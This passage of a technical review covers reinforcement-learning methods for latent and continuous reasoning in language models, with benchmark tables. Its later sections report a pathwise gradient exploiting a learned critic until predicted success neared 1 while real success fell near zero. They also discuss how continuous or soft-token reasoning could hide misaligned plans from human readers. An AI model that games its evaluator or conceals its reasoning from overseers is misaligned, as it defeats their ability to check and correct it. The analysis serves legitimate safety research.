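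The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. The average score was 0.13 points higher than with GRPO on ordinary tokens for one attempt, and 2.19 points higher over 32 attempts. Two of the five sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either raises the average by 0.67 points. The single-attempt result is therefore a tie, and the gain over 32 attempts is equivalent to solving about three more problems in those two sets.

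The mixtures in this method are also close to real tokens. Even when two tokens are equally likely, a temperature of 0.1 puts at least 90% of the weight on one of them in 89% of draws. A temperature of 0.25 blends the tokens more, but it made training collapse.

### Instability and missing probabilities

*Latent-GRPO* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that have already learned to reason in mixtures by imitation. Applying plain GRPO to these models consistently made training collapse. The paper identifies three causes and proposes a remedy for each:

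1. Noise can push the vectors into regions where the model's reasoning never ends. The program leaves responses that reach the length limit out of the group average and gives them no update.
2. After a correct answer, SofT-GRPO's update lowers the probability of any token that had low noise, even though that token was part of a successful mixture. The program shifts the noise so that it is always positive.
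3. Two correct solutions may begin differently, and a model that learns from both may start with an average of the two that leads nowhere. Only the likeliest correct response updates the first vector.

The second diagnosis is debatable. An exact score-function gradient *should* lower the weight of those tokens, because the successful draw gave them less weight than usual. With the shifted noise, the update is no longer the gradient of the average reward, and the paper calls its formula a surrogate. In practice, though, accuracy dropped sharply without the shift, and training eventually collapsed.

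The average scores on one attempt, with the average length of the reasoning in steps, were:

| Method | Easier problems (Llama 1B) | Length | Harder problems (Qwen 7B) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 52.7 | 63 | 29.9 | 4,798 |
| Written reasoning, GRPO | 58.0 | 94 | 37.5 | 5,466 |
| Latent reasoning, imitation only | 50.5 | 20 | 27.0 | 1,309 |
| Latent reasoning, SofT-GRPO | 50.7 | 20 | 24.4 | 1,491 |
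| Latent reasoning, Latent-GRPO | 58.3 | 21 | 41.7 | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO improved on its starting model by 7.86 and 14.77 points. On the harder problems, it also beat GRPO on written reasoning by 4.27 points with less than a third of the steps. This is the best result for latent reasoning in these comparisons. However, the written-reasoning GRPO run on the easier problems collapsed later in training, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

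Models like Coconut don't produce their vectors from a list of probabilities, so a score-function method has no log-probability to differentiate. They also reason for a fixed number of steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called SLPO. It creates variety with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. To score a vector from a sampled chain, SLPO runs the network four more times with different units off, fits a normal distribution to the four results, and uses its log-density. When the answer is good, training moves the centre of that distribution toward the sampled vector. The sampled vectors stay fixed, so again no gradient passes through the sampled chain.

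A small added network outputs the probability $\rho_t$ of stopping at step $t$. A chain of length $t$ therefore has probability $\rho_t \prod_{k<t}(1-\rho_k)$. This probability also enters the score-function update. Harder problems tended to get longer chains, but the correlation was modest (0.26 on test problems).

SLPO was applied to Coconut and to CODI, which learns latent reasoning by imitating a model that writes its reasoning out. Average single-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 0.07 to 2.7 points. The smaller CODI model gained least, while its average number of reasoning steps nearly doubled from 6 to 11.7. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose in all 12 comparisons, by up to 12 points.

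Simpler reinforcement learning methods may sometimes be enough. Zheng and Lee found that GRPO with plain Gaussian noise clearly improved Coconut once they chose a suitable noise level, but the same method gave no stable benefit on SIM-CoT, a more accurate successor.

### What keeps the pathwise gradient out

The discrete decision to stop needn't block the gradient either. We can compute the loss at every possible length and average the losses, weighted by the probability of stopping at each length. This average is a smooth function of the stopping probabilities. SLPO prepares its stopping network in a similar way, by drawing an answer at every length from 3 to 12 and raising the probability of the lengths that gave a correct answer. Drawing ten answers per chain is practical, but a chain of thousands of steps would need a coarser choice of lengths or a score-function update for the decision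 to stop.

The amount of computation is therefore the most general obstacle. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) avoids the sequential backward pass by giving the model reference reasoning states during training, so it can process all the steps at once. This requires written reasoning for the model to imitate, like the reference translations that Jauregi Unanue and colleagues used. The score-function methods need neither reference reasoning nor a sequential backward pass. They also provide the random variation that a deterministic chain lacks.

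The mixed gradient becomes practical when the latent part is small. *GradCuit* (2026) inserts a few adjustable vectors at a middle layer of a language model and optimises them while the model is in use. It multiplies the gradient of the generated tokens' log-probability by a reward and sends it to the vectors through the model's attention. Every generated token can attend to the vectors directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a long chain. The method raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 points over ordinary written reasoning across five models and three benchmarks.

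### A pathwise gradient for continuous text

The most direct test of a pathwise reward gradient in a continuous language model came in October 2026. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained ELF, with 105 million parameters, on four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a program can check. The final choice of tokens and the right-or-wrong check still block the gradient, so they train a critic to predict, from the half-finished embeddings, the probability that the final text will pass. The procedure, called CFRL, repeats these steps:

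1. Run the generator without gradients to a step in the middle of the process.
2. Take one more denoising step, give the result to the critic, and backpropagate the critic's prediction through that step to the generator's weights.
3. Generate complete texts with the updated model, check them, and retrain the critic's output layers on the results.

The gradient passes through only one step, which is enough because ELF, like an image generator, revises its whole output at every step.

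Han and colleagues compared two critics with a score-function version that treats each noisy denoising step as an action. One critic pools the text into a single vector before making its prediction, while the other makes a prediction at every position. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
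| Score-function | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| Pathwise, pooled critic | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Pathwise, critic for each position | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |

They also measured the gradient noise directly, before any reinforcement learning. They split a set of responses into two random halves, averaged the gradients in each half, and compared the directions of the two averages. The pathwise averages began to agree at 256 responses, while the score-function averages agreed no better than pure noise even at 2,048. For GPT-2, a model of similar size that writes ordinary tokens, the score-function averages agreed better than noise at 1,024 responses.

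So making the model's output continuous made the pathwise gradient possible, but it also put the score-function gradient at a greater disadvantage than in the model that writes tokens. As with noisy image samplers, each step perturbs thousands of numbers, and a single reward gives little information about which of those changes helped.

The critic also had to be retrained as the generator changed. When Han and colleagues stopped retraining it on Game24, its predicted probability of success approached 1 while the actual success rate fell to almost zero. An exact check revealed the failure, so this is clear evidence that a pathwise gradient can exploit a learned evaluator of continuous text. It doesn't show that a score-function gradient would have exploited the critic more slowly, because they didn't train with one against the same frozen critic.

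GPT-2 still did much better on Countdown (60.9%) and Knights and Knaves (92.8%) when it was also trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a large model or on ordinary writing.

### Would differentiable reasoning be safer?

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant argued that continuous reasoning could make models safer because it can remove the need for a reward model. Take a task that no program can grade, such as writing a joke. Developers usually need a reward model to improve written reasoning on such a task, and the policy may learn to exploit it. If the reasoning is continuous, they can collect good answers $a^*$ and minimise

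$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, h_\theta(x))$$

by backpropagating through the whole chain. The model learns to reason in whatever way makes good answers likely, and there is no grader to fool. Coconut already trains with this loss once its curriculum has removed all the written steps.

One reply was that written reasoning can be trained toward the same goal. If $r$ is a sampled chain of thought, let its reward be $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, r)$, the probability that the model gives the good answer after writing $r$. The average of this reward over chains is exactly the model's overall probability of giving that answer. Its gradient is

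$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, r)\big].$$

The first term is a score-function gradient for the reasoning, and the second is ordinary training on the answer. This also needs no reward model, so the objective can't explain why continuous reasoning would be safer. If it is safer, backpropagation would have to tend to find better-behaved solutions than sampling does, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence for that.

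A practical objection to the original argument is that the reward would be very small, about $10^{-15}$ for a 50-token joke whose tokens each have probability 0.5. Developers could use the log-probability instead, but the signal would still be a single noisy number for each chain, and they might go back to reward models because those are easier to use. The safety case therefore depends on the method being practical, and long differentiable chains also require a lot of computation. The same participant accepted that imitating good answers would not be enough for agents, which act in an environment and use tools, and that they would still need reinforcement learning. A developer with a differentiable chain could also attach a reward model to it, which would let the optimiser exploit that model's errors directly.

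The other objection is that people could no longer read the reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in models like Coconut, and points out that continuous thoughts have no inherent meaning as text. A written chain of thought doesn't record everything a model computes, but later steps depend on it, so a reader has some chance of noticing a bad plan. Replacing it with vectors removes that check, and the training advantage of doing so remains unproven.

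Soft tokens are a partial exception, because one can list the words in each mixture. Zheng and colleagues found that the most likely words in their trained model's mixtures still formed readable text, though some mixtures gave high weight to both "Yeah" and "No". Such a list could still mislead readers. Khashabi and colleagues had trained soft prompts whose nearest words were unrelated to what the prompts did, and a model trained through its own mixtures might similarly learn to use differences in the weights too small for a reader to notice.
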